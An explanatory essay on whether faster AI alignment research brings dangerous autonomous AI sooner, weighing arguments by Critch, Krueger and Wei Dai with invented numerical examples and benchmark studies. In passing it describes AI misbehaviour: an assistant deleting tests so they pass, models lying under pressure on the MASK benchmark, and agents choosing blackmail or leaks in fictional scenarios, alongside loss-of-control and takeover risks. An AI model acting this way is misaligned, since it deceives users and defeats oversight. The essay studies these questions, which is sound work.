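# Does faster alignment progress bring dangerous autonomous AI sooner or later?

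## What the question asks

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers work on making systems aligned and on checking whether a given system is. Most of them hope to make advanced AI less dangerous, but some worry that their progress might bring dangerous autonomous AI into use sooner, because a company whose systems reliably do what it wants has more reason to use them and less reason to watch them closely. Other researchers think this effect is small or worth accepting. Still others think alignment work delays dangerous AI, because it also uncovers faults that make companies wait.

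People disagree about this question partly because they have different views of how AI companies behave, and partly because they use one word for several things. The confusion over the word is easier to clear up.

### The terms

If a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that fails its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests so that nothing fails. The two assistants may be equally skilled but use their skill differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines misalignment as a tendency to use capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The debate about deployment mostly concerns developers and users. A system can be aligned in this narrow sense and still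 be unsafe, for example when it faithfully helps a user write ransomware.

Alignment progress is any result that makes alignment easier to produce or check. A training method would count if it reduced the share of sessions in which the assistant deletes tests from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. So would a tool that detects the deletions, even though it doesn't change the assistant's behaviour.

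Deployment means putting a system to real work. It is external when the users are outside the company, as with a public chatbot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. For example, a company's engineers might use an unreleased model to write code and launch training runs. Such systems often have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and regulators have no independent way of knowing that they exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies that don't test these systems systematically before internal use are likely to discover faults only after something has failed. One model can therefore have two deployment dates, and the internal one may go unnoticed outside the company.

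An autonomous system carries out long tasks without a person approving each step. If told on Monday to speed up a company's database, it might write, test and install new code, then report back on Wednesday. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each action before the system takes it. The same model can work either way. Autonomy depends on both a system's skill and what people permit it to do, and trust in its alignment can change what they permit.

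Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. A six-month takeoff would be fast, and a ten-year one slow. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, distinguishes takeoff from "timelines", the wait before takeoff starts. Forecasters measure takeoff from different starting points, so one forecaster's two-year takeoff may not be comparable with another's. METR counts from the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) offers an earlier starting point, the full automation of coding. The end point in that model is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

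### The later of two dates

A developer that acts consistently deploys a system at the later of two dates. The capability date is when the system becomes capable enough to be useful. The acceptance date is when the developer's estimate of the risk falls to its acceptance threshold, the highest estimated risk of catastrophe at which it will still deploy. In symbols:

deployment date = max(capability date, acceptance date)

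This is a simplification, because Bengio and colleagues allow that a risk threshold may be qualitative, and a company may never write one down. But any company that would refuse to deploy a system it thought likely to cause a disaster, and would deploy one it thought harmless, has a threshold somewhere in between.

Suppose a developer estimates in month 0 that a system has an 8% risk of causing a catastrophe, and will deploy it once the estimate falls to 1%, which takes three halvings. If alignment research halves the estimate every 12 months, the developer deploys the system in month 36. If the system is useful from month 12, it goes unused for two years. If better research halves the estimate every 6 months, the developer deploys the system in month 18. The faster research moves deployment 18 months earlier, but the estimated risk at deployment is still 1%.

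If the other numbers stay the same but the system becomes useful only in month 48, the developer deploys in that month whether the research is fast or slow. Faster research then lowers the risk but doesn't change the deployment date unless it also makes the system more capable. The last row of the table assumes that it does, so that the system becomes useful a year earlier.

| Situation | Capability date | Acceptance date | Deployment | Estimated risk at deployment |
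|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful early, slow alignment research | month 12 | month 36 | month 36 | 1% |
| Useful early, fast alignment research | month 12 | month 18 | month 18 | 1% |
| Useful late, slow alignment research | month 48 | month 36 | month 48 | 0.5% |
| Useful late, fast alignment research | month 48 | month 18 | month 48 | 0.03% |
| Useful late, fast research that also adds capability | month 36 | month 18 | month 36 | 0.13% |

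Research can also push the acceptance date back. Suppose that in month 30, with slow research, an audit uncovers a fault and the developer multiplies its estimate by four. The estimate then needs two more halvings, which moves the acceptance date from month 36 to month 60. Even the system that would have been deployed in month 48, when it became useful enough, is now delayed by a year. So alignment progress changes the deployment date when the acceptance date is, or becomes, later than the date the system is useful enough, or when the progress adds capability to a system that was not yet useful enough.

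The numbers are invented, and the example assumes the system doesn't change. A real developer would probably use the idle months to build a stronger model, with a new and perhaps higher risk. How a developer should set its threshold is a separate problem that also involves some mathematics.

The acceptance date also depends on what the developer believes, which may be wrong. A convincing but wrong safety result brings deployment forward just as a sound one does. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, report the objection that safety work will create a false perception of safety and cause companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, though they thought the field should be on guard later. Because developers' beliefs can be wrong, it may also matter whether researchers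 solve problems that company leaders can see and understand or problems that they cannot (the writer Wei Dai calls these legible and illegible problems).

Alignment work could move the two dates by four routes:

- It makes systems more useful, since people want a system that does what they ask, and this brings the capability date forward.
- It earns systems permission to act alone, because a developer that trusts a system can stop approving each step.
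- It lets systems do AI research, which brings forward the capability dates of the systems that come after them.
- It reveals faults, which raises the developer's estimate of the risk and pushes the acceptance date back.

The third of these is already part of some AI companies' strategy. Kwon and Casper report that several leading developers are pursuing AI that designs experiments, analyses results and writes code for AI research, and that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

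### Three questions that people run together

People often complain that alignment research speeds up deployment. Whether it does harm this way involves at least three questions: does it change the date of deployment, does it lower the risk at that date, and is any reduction in risk worth deploying earlier?

Faster alignment progress can change when a system arrives, how risky it is, or both. In the table, the system that is useful early arrives 18 months sooner at the same estimated risk, while the system that is useful late arrives on the same day at a much lower one. In the last row, the system arrives a year sooner, with a quarter of the estimated risk that slow research would have left. Whether that outcome is good depends on how valuable the lost year would have been.

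A year of waiting is valuable if people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast society should scale up a risky technology, points out that going slowly allows time for laws and institutions as well as for technical remedies such as safety research. The model can represent this by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which stays the same or falls once the technology is widely used. Early deployment then leaves less time to make the technology safe before it spreads, and may make it harder to do so afterwards.

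Delaying AI also carries risk, because AI is not the only danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that one more year of delay might well reduce the total risk to humanity, but that a delay of centuries probably would not. It assumes that alignment research has diminishing returns, so that at some point another year of research reduces risk by less than the year adds by giving people more time to build other dangerous technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Someone who accepts this argument can agree that alignment research hastens deployment and still support it, if the research has already provided most of the safety that waiting would bring.

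### Why "dangerous" matters

In this question, dangerous autonomous AI means AI that is capable enough to do lasting damage and too poorly aligned for the freedom it has. In the worst cases, it leads to what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. If a well-aligned system goes into use in month 18 instead of month 36, autonomous AI has arrived sooner, but it may not be dangerous. Counting that system as dangerous would make the answer "sooner" by definition.

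Deploying well-aligned systems early could still do harm. The developer may have misjudged the system. Even if it judged correctly, Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes a "stability problem" in which solving alignment for one AI system does not solve it for all of them, and the systems that one's enemies build may not respect human values. A well-aligned system that does AI research could also help its developer build a more capable successor before anyone knows how to align that successor. The relevant date is therefore when the first dangerous system appears. That system may not be the one that the alignment work improved, and it may belong to a different company.

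### Differential technological development

The question draws on an older idea about steering technology, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors developed before biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology developed before many independent powers can attack with it. On this view, alignment research is an obvious thing to speed up.

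The policy assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones and advance them separately. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a 1955 objection by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote that the parts of technology were too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. He estimated that attempts to keep secret military science separate from open science had succeeded for perhaps half a decade.

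One of Nielsen's more recent examples is a shield against nuclear missiles. It looks protective, but many analysts argued that it would make the country behind it more likely to strike first, since that country would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence because he thought it would help with the other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today. He also finds alignment research hard to classify. He counts successful alignment work as differential technological development, but in a footnote to the same notes he repeats his view that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

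Work on a safety goal often also raises a model's general capabilities, a side effect called a capabilities externality. For instance, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, and so more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use the term, recommend that researchers measure both effects and show that safety improved more than general capabilities did. They give anomaly detection as a case where this is possible. Image classifiers that are better at detecting anomalous inputs are usually more accurate too, but some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

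The test applies only to the capability date. A method that doesn't make a system more capable may still lead the system's developer to conclude that it is safe enough to use. If the developer was waiting for that, it will deploy the system sooner.

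## The case that alignment advances bring deployment forward

In June 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that advances in alignment almost always shorten the time until very capable AI arrives, because AI companies use these advances almost immediately. Making AI systems do what users want lets a company ship products sooner, and making them do what its own developers want lets it build internal tools sooner.

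Suppose a company has a coding model that writes good programs but sometimes ignores an instruction to leave customer data alone. Few customers will buy it as an autonomous agent, and the company's engineers won't leave it running overnight. If someone finds a training method that makes the model follow the instruction, both groups may change their minds within weeks, even though the model writes no better code. The engineers can then use it to help build the next model.

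Critch presented his argument as a reply to two beliefs he called myths. One is that technical progress on safety or alignment helps humanity whatever state humanity is in. He answered that people can misuse any such advance, so its effect depends on who has it. For instance, a model that reliably obeys its user will help build an unsafe successor if asked.

Critch thinks the effect of safety research on timelines doesn't determine whether it protects people. A safety team can publish a result that brings powerful AI sooner, and people may be better or worse off for it. This contradicts the other myth, that AI research runs along a single line from safety to capabilities and that work near the safety end both protects people and lengthens timelines.

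Critch didn't claim that shorter timelines are always worse. If developers wait while chip factories keep producing, whoever builds powerful AI can run it on a large stock of spare hardware, and its abilities may jump abruptly. An earlier arrival could avoid this "compute overhang". Critch was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because he thought it helped the public come to grips with what was happening, though he said he might be wrong. He therefore asked alignment researchers to work out how companies and governments would use their results, rather than to stop their research.

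Critch based his claims on about fifteen years of following the debate, and he did not estimate how much time alignment advances save. His mechanism is most convincing for work that makes systems better at following instructions. It is less convincing for work that gives a company nothing to ship, such as an audit that exposes a fault. One reader who otherwise agreed with him made an exception for frightening demonstrations and tests of dangerous capabilities, which they considered clearly good.

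### The ditch of danger

Critch explains why alignment brings systems into use sooner, but not why those systems would be dangerous. David Krueger, another AI researcher, offers an explanation in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A developer has little reason to deploy a poorly aligned system, because it doesn't do what anyone wants. As alignment improves, the system starts to do useful work, but it still makes mistakes and nobody understands how it works. The developer now has a strong incentive to deploy a system that nobody should trust. Krueger calls this range of partial alignment the "ditch of danger". A system is out of the ditch only when it is aligned well enough to deserve the trust people place in it.

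If an AI agent that manages a company's servers wrecks something every day, the company will switch it off. The company will probably keep an agent that wrecks something once a year, because it saves a lot of money, even though no one can say whether the next failure will be a lost file or something far worse. Alignment research that reduces failures from daily to yearly therefore makes the agent safer to use, but also leads the company to use it.

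*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the same situation a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. The cause in both accounts is an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The developer collects the revenue, but nearly all of the people who would die in a catastrophe are outsiders. Krueger adds that each developer invests too little in existential safety because it is a common good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it.

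A little algebra shows how wide the ditch can be. Let *p* be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, *G* the developer's gain from deploying it, *U* the gain to everyone else, *L* the loss that the developer counts as its own, and *S* the loss to everyone. A developer that looks only at its own account deploys when *G* > *pL*. Deployment benefits people overall only when *G* + *U* > *pS*. The system is therefore in the ditch when

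(*G* + *U*) / *S* < *p* < *G* / *L*

Krueger gives the example of a system that earns its developer $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Suppose that other people gain a further $9 billion, that the developer counts only the loss of its company, worth $100 billion, and that each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million. The developer will then deploy at any risk below 1 in 100, but society should accept only a risk below 1 in 8 million. Krueger's system falls between these thresholds, so the developer will deploy it even though the expected loss is $80 billion and the total gain is $10 billion.

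Suppose that alignment research cuts a system's risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that this persuades the developer to deploy a system it had previously held back. Everyone else now faces a risk that they didn't face before. The risk would have to fall by another factor of 40,000 before deployment was worthwhile for society. Alignment can also make deployment worthwhile for the developer but not for society by raising *G*, since a more obedient system is worth more to its developer. Krueger stresses this route, whereas *Safeguarding the Safeguards* stresses the fall in risk.

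All the numbers except Krueger's are invented, and the result depends heavily on *L*. A developer whose leaders count their own and their families' lives has a larger *L* and a narrower ditch. Krueger said that he would want to turn down the billion dollars himself, but that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very soon. His example alone doesn't support that conclusion. If each deployment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe, it would take about 700,000 independent deployments to bring the overall chance to one half. At one in a thousand, it would take about 700. His pessimism is reasonable if developers accept much higher risks than the one in his example, or if very many of them take the bet.

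Krueger doesn't think better alignment would be enough even for systems that got across the ditch. He asks what would happen if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. If only the head of one AI company woke up that way, power would become extremely concentrated. He compares the first case to AI aligned with its users and the second to AI aligned with its developer.

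### The "alignment tax" and the human in the loop

Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money spent or performance lost in making a system aligned. Some add that the tax can be negative, because an aligned system is more useful than an unaligned one. If so, companies will align their systems out of self-interest.

Krueger hates the term "alignment tax" because it assumes that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Much of the cost of safety comes from assurance (finding out whether the system is safe) and from precautions such as keeping a human in the loop. A training method can make a model more obedient and more profitable without making assurance or precautions any cheaper. People who report a negative alignment tax may therefore be describing a system that is heading for failure, because its developers have done the profitable part of alignment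 but not the expensive part.

He expects the slowdown from human oversight to grow very large. An organisation may now take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system could decide in milliseconds. A project with 50 rounds of day-long experiments and two weeks of discussion after each round would take about two years, compared with 50 days without the discussions. A developer that wants to be responsible gives up most of that speed, while a less careful one can ask the system to improve its own design.

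Krueger calls this unused speed the "human out of the loop overhang". He raises it against people who oppose a pause in AI development because of the hardware overhang that Critch also mentions. He thinks the jump from removing human decisions will be much larger than any jump from spare chips, and that it will be possible whether or not developers pause. He doesn't estimate the size of either jump, but his point weakens the suggestion that an early arrival would make progress gradual. It also gives alignment research a second way to hasten dangerous autonomy, because people are more willing to stop checking a system that has behaved well. Each improvement in alignment therefore makes it easier to take humans out of the loop, including when the system does AI research.

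### Safety research that adds capability

Alignment work may also make systems more capable in general, and some measurements support this. Hendrycks and Mazeika explained in 2022 how it could happen when researchers treat learning people's preferences as a safety goal. People prefer cleverer answers, so a model trained to please them tends to become more capable. Search engines, advertising systems and translation programs already learned from user feedback. Researchers had begun to train language models in a similar way, on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly.

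Work that makes models more capable can also raise their safety scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large mass of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. A researcher can therefore raise a safety score by building a more capable model, without making it any safer than ordinary progress would have.

This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to report capability alongside safety. They also suggested goals that should add less capability. For example, researchers working on truthfulness could aim at honesty and well-judged confidence and leave accuracy to others. Some researchers might reply that they need stronger models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that plenty of neglected problems don't require stronger models, and that the rest of the field would build them anyway.

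Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, tested how closely safety scores followed capability. They used 26 chat models and proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put each test on the same scale.
2. They found the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it became its capability score.
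3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation with the capability score. A correlation of 100% means that both put the models in the same order, and −100% means that the orders are opposite.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
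| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as alignment benchmarks. Scores on both correlated strongly with general capability, compared with an average correlation of only 67.5% among the capability tests themselves. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability in this way. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". However, more capable models were more sycophantic and somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks.

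These figures describe an earlier generation of models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They also support only part of the case, because they show that more capable models got better alignment scores but not that alignment work made the models more capable. To show that, a researcher would have to apply an alignment method to one model and measure its abilities before and after.

### Tests on newer models

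Later studies suggest that the link to capability depends on the benchmark's task. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other tests of the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. But none of the study's seven safety categories covers user preference, so the study doesn't update the two alignment figures from 2024.

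Capability seems to do little to make models honest under pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, then asked them about the same facts neutrally. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted the neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). The benchmark measures accuracy and honesty separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended, whereas tests of truthfulness had mixed them together.

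The 2024 study treated Chatbot Arena scores as a measure of alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025) treats scores from the same site, since renamed LMArena, as a measure of general capability. It finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's score and its tendency to avoid unsafe actions, so the models users preferred were hardly any safer than the rest.

Results for agents are similar but less certain. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that models with higher scores on exam-style knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding such acts was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 in a larger set of 40, and is so uncertain that the true correlation could be close to zero. *A Benchmark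 for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 23 percentage points.

These results weaken the claim that alignment research is just capability research. Training a model to please users probably makes it more capable, but there is less reason to expect that from training it not to lie under pressure. Whether Critch's "almost always" holds for that kind of work depends on whether a company was holding a system back because the system lied.

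The same results make the ditch of danger more plausible, because they show that a model can become more useful and popular without becoming more trustworthy. None of the studies measured release dates, though, so they can't show how much sooner alignment work led any company to deploy a system.

### Whether a larger risk of losing control changes the answer

One reader replied to Critch that alignment can be worth advancing even if it shortens timelines. The reader argued that AI could destroy the world either by pursuing a goal nobody intended, because human goals are very hard to specify, or by faithfully obeying the wrong people. If the first danger is much larger, making AI more obedient helps on balance, even if AI arrives sooner. On this view, Critch's conclusion follows from his particular beliefs about AI, and people who disagree with him haven't made a logical error.

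The reply is right that the sizes of the two dangers matter. If the risk of losing control is 20% and the risk from people misusing obedient AI is 2%, halving the first lowers the total by ten percentage points, and earlier arrival would have to add ten points to cancel the gain. If the figures are reversed, halving the risk of losing control lowers the total by only one point.

But the reply works best if developers would deploy the system anyway. In Krueger's ditch, they deploy it because alignment has improved, and the main risk is then losing control. Someone can therefore think that loss of control is by far the larger danger and still worry that partial progress on alignment will cause it.

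Risk also depends on what happens after deployment. The developer in the earlier example deploys in month 36 if alignment research is slow and in month 18 if it is fast. We can assume that in either case the system starts with a hazard of 0.1%, meaning a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each month of use, and add up the risk until month 60.

| Alignment research | Months in use | Hazard after deployment | Total risk by month 60 |
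|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 24 | stays at 0.1% a month | 2.4% |
| Fast | 42 | stays at 0.1% a month | 4.1% |
| Slow | 24 | halves every 12 months | 1.3% |
| Fast | 42 | halves every 6 months | 0.9% |

If the hazard stays the same after deployment, faster research raises the total risk, because people live with the system for longer. This might happen if the developer uses each improvement to give the system more freedom or to replace it with a more capable one. If researchers keep making the system safer at the same pace as before deployment, faster research lowers the total risk, despite the earlier start. The reply to Critch is therefore stronger the more developers use later alignment advances to make their systems safer rather than to take more risk.

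## The case that the effect depends on which problems are solved

Critch thinks that almost every alignment advance brings powerful AI sooner. Wei Dai thinks the effect depends on whether the people who decide on deployment can see the problem that the advance solves. He made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), after feeling bad about the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers to do this work, but he concluded that he had really wanted them to work on problems that most people were overlooking.

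His argument runs as follows:

1. Some safety problems are legible. Company leaders and policymakers understand them, so they are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while such a problem looks unsolved.
2. Other problems are illegible, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy a system although nobody has solved them.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner.
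4. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems before the system is in use.
5. For someone who wants to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative value, much like work on capabilities.

Developers don't count illegible problems when they estimate risk. A developer that accepts a risk of up to 1% may therefore deploy a system because it estimates the risk at 1%, when the true risk is 8%.

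Wei Dai thinks researchers can help most by making illegible problems legible. He considers this almost as good as solving them, because leaders who understand a problem will wait for a solution. He ranks it above working directly on an illegible problem, since a company is unlikely to build a solution into its systems if its leaders don't know what the solution is for.

### What the two kinds of problem look like

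Wei Dai thinks the most legible problems are the ones that hold up a release. Most AI companies wouldn't release a chatbot that said it wanted humans to go extinct or helped terrorists build biological weapons on request.

He left illegible problems out of his original post because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. After many readers asked for examples, he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain. They include:

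- Power may corrupt people. If AI gives someone control of space colonies or vast virtual worlds, that person's values may change for the worse, or may turn out to have been bad all along.
- AI systems may manipulate people, whether or not anyone intended it.
- AI systems may coordinate so well that ever larger organisations can run efficiently, which would concentrate wealth and power.
- AI systems may be bad at philosophy, so that people who rely on them for safety research or moral advice make catastrophic mistakes.

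A company could fix every fault its customers notice without addressing any of these four problems. Even a system that follows its owner's instructions perfectly gives the owner power that might corrupt them.

Wei Dai says that some of the problems on his list have become more legible over the years, but he doubts that anyone can make all of them legible to the people who matter. Drawing on a discussion with a reader, Will Petillo, he suggests that researchers could instead convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, and that basing deployment decisions only on visible problems is very risky. A developer that accepted this would add an allowance for unseen problems to its risk estimate. With a threshold of 1% and an allowance of 5%, it would not deploy even after solving every problem it knew about.

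### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the risk from illegible problems is 10% today and that research reduces it at a continuous rate of 5% a year. After *t* years it is

illegible risk = 10% × e^(−0.05*t*)

The developer also faces a legible problem and will deploy only when the risk from it falls to 1%. Slow research on that problem reaches this threshold in year 10, when the illegible risk is about 6.1%, while fast research reaches it in year 5, when the illegible risk is still about 7.8%. The faster research therefore makes deployment more dangerous, even though the developer sees the same 1% risk in both cases.

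The opposite happens if the developer would have deployed in year 5 anyway. Suppose slow research would have left the legible risk at 5% that year. Fast research cuts it to 1% and leaves the illegible risk unchanged.

| Developer | Research on the legible problem | Deployment | Legible risk | Illegible risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a solution | slow | year 10 | 1% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
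| Waits for a solution | fast | year 5 | 1% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Deploys in year 5 regardless | slow | year 5 | 5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |
| Deploys in year 5 regardless | fast | year 5 | 1% | 7.8% | 8.8% |

Fast research adds 1.7 percentage points of risk if the developer waits and removes 4 points if it doesn't. A researcher who doesn't know whether the developer will wait should still do the research unless the chance that it will is above about 70%. The exact figure means little because all the inputs are invented, but it shows that the mere possibility that leaders wait isn't enough to support Wei Dai's conclusion.

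The case against solving legible problems also depends on people using the delay well. Wei Dai says that researchers and funders tend to neglect illegible problems because they can't see them either. If so, the delay may help little. If the risk from illegible problems fell by only 1% a year, waiting from year 5 to year 10 would reduce it from 9.5% to 9.0%. This weakens the case against solving legible problems, but it strengthens the case for making illegible ones legible, because that could bring in more researchers as well as delay deployment.

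### When an illegible problem becomes legible

In the discussion under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai also concludes that work on a problem can quickly turn from helpful to harmful once somebody makes the problem legible, if other illegible problems remain. He wants researchers and organisations to change direction when this happens, although habit and institutional momentum will push them to carry on.

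The 10% illegible risk in the example could consist of two problems, A and B, of 5% each. Assuming researchers have dealt with the original legible problem, the developer can deploy from year 5. If A becomes legible, more researchers work on it and its risk falls at 20% a year, but the developer waits to deploy until that risk reaches 1%.

| What researchers do about A | Deployment | Risk from A | Risk from B | Sum |
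|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the old pace, with A illegible | year 5 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Solve A while it is illegible | year 5 | 0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Make A legible | year 8 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Make A legible, then double the pace of work on it | year 5 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 4.6% |

Making A legible is almost as good as solving it, as Wei Dai says, partly because the developer's delay also gives researchers three more years to work on B. Once A is legible, doubling the pace of work on it does slight harm, but only if the developer is willing to wait. If the developer never waits, making A legible still helps, though less, because the extra researchers reduce the total to 5.7% in year 5. Doubling the pace then reduces it further.

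Wei Dai thinks that even a group that campaigns for caution can run into this problem. One reader suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that now warns the public about AI, was already making problems legible. Wei Dai agreed, but thought MIRI focused too much on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no more reason to hold AI back, even though many other problems would remain.

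Some readers objected to the idea that researchers should move on. One argued that the best time to work on a problem is probably when it is most legible, just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then test their ideas. For example, they can deliberately train a small model to show a particular fault (a "model organism") and see which methods remove it. Wei Dai had compared problems that were equally easy to make progress on, but the reader replied that legible problems are usually easier. In the numerical example, the loss from doubling the pace is only 0.3 points, so a fairly small benefit elsewhere would outweigh it.

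Another reader noted that problems usually become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem can help others understand it. Failed attempts can have this effect too. A third reader gave the example of defences against jailbreaks. If researchers keep breaking every defence, their results support a more cautious policy, even though jailbreaks are already a legible problem.

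### If leaders don't wait

Several readers doubted the first step of the argument. One, who called it the "halt assumption", wrote that leaders haven't stopped even though everyone can already see that alignment is unsolved. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

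Wei Dai replied that the argument could be restated for "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", whether or not those are the legible ones. The restated argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrower. To tell whether their work is harmful, researchers have to ask whether leaders would hold back a system because of the problem, rather than whether leaders understand it, and the answer may be no for most alignment work.

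One reader, who called Wei Dai's model "far too simplified", described Carlsmith's work at Anthropic as work on the model spec, the document that sets out how a company's models should behave. The reader thought that everybody at the company understands what a bad spec is, but that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of one. In the reader's view, without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as fast and with a worse spec, which would make a takeover more likely. On these assumptions, his work belongs in the last two rows of the first table, where research only lowers the risk. Wei Dai accepted that someone in Carlsmith's position could make illegible problems legible to colleagues, and hoped Carlsmith would do more of this.

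The evidence from past releases is ambiguous. One reader agreed that there were many bad signs but added that current systems weren't that dangerous. A company that releases a faulty chatbot might still hold back a system that could kill people. The Pentagon contract shows that an embarrassing, widely publicised fault did not put off a large customer, but it is weak evidence of what leaders would do if they expected a catastrophe.

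One reader of Wei Dai's list raised a more pessimistic objection to his preferred remedy, arguing that even leaders who understand a problem can't act on it, because investors will press them to speed up again or replace them, or a competitor will overtake them. Another answered that the heads of AI companies would gladly accept a solution to loss of control, since they too would die without one. Wei Dai replied that safety probably requires people to override the market, for instance through international agreements or regulation. If he is right, researchers need to make illegible problems legible to governments as well as companies.

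### Whether illegible problems can wait

The argument also assumes that people need to solve the illegible problems before deployment. One reader thought people could postpone most of the philosophical ones if the AI was corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. They could build such an AI and then use it to help with metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Another reader thought many of these problems matter only once AI is extremely capable, so people should leave them to aligned superintelligent systems.

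Wei Dai answered the first reader with a problem he calls "morality is scary". He thinks that human morality often comes from contests for status, which exaggerate random parts of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. Someone has to decide how to correct a corrigible AI, and that person may have frightening values. The reader agreed that this was a real disadvantage but thought it might be easier to solve than Wei Dai assumed, and suggested that corrigibility's other advantages made it worth trying.

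The answer probably differs from problem to problem. If an early system concentrates power in a few hands, people may never be able to undo it, so more time beforehand is valuable. A mistake about the foundations of probability seems easier to correct later, as long as nobody has based an irreversible decision on it. In the worked example, people could postpone a problem like the second with little loss, and the 1.7 points of extra risk from early deployment would shrink.

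Some problems may also be illegible because they aren't important. The reader who raised the halt assumption later argued that the longer a problem goes without a clear account of how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. The reader had seen few items on Wei Dai's list move from esoteric to compelling, and feared that Wei Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Earlier, when the reader suspected that researchers neglect many such problems for good reason, Wei Dai had pointed to an older list of philosophical problems and to a philosopher who thought them important but saw little interest among AI researchers in working on them. Trying to describe the catastrophe seems a reasonable test, since it will either make the problem legible or give people some reason to drop it.

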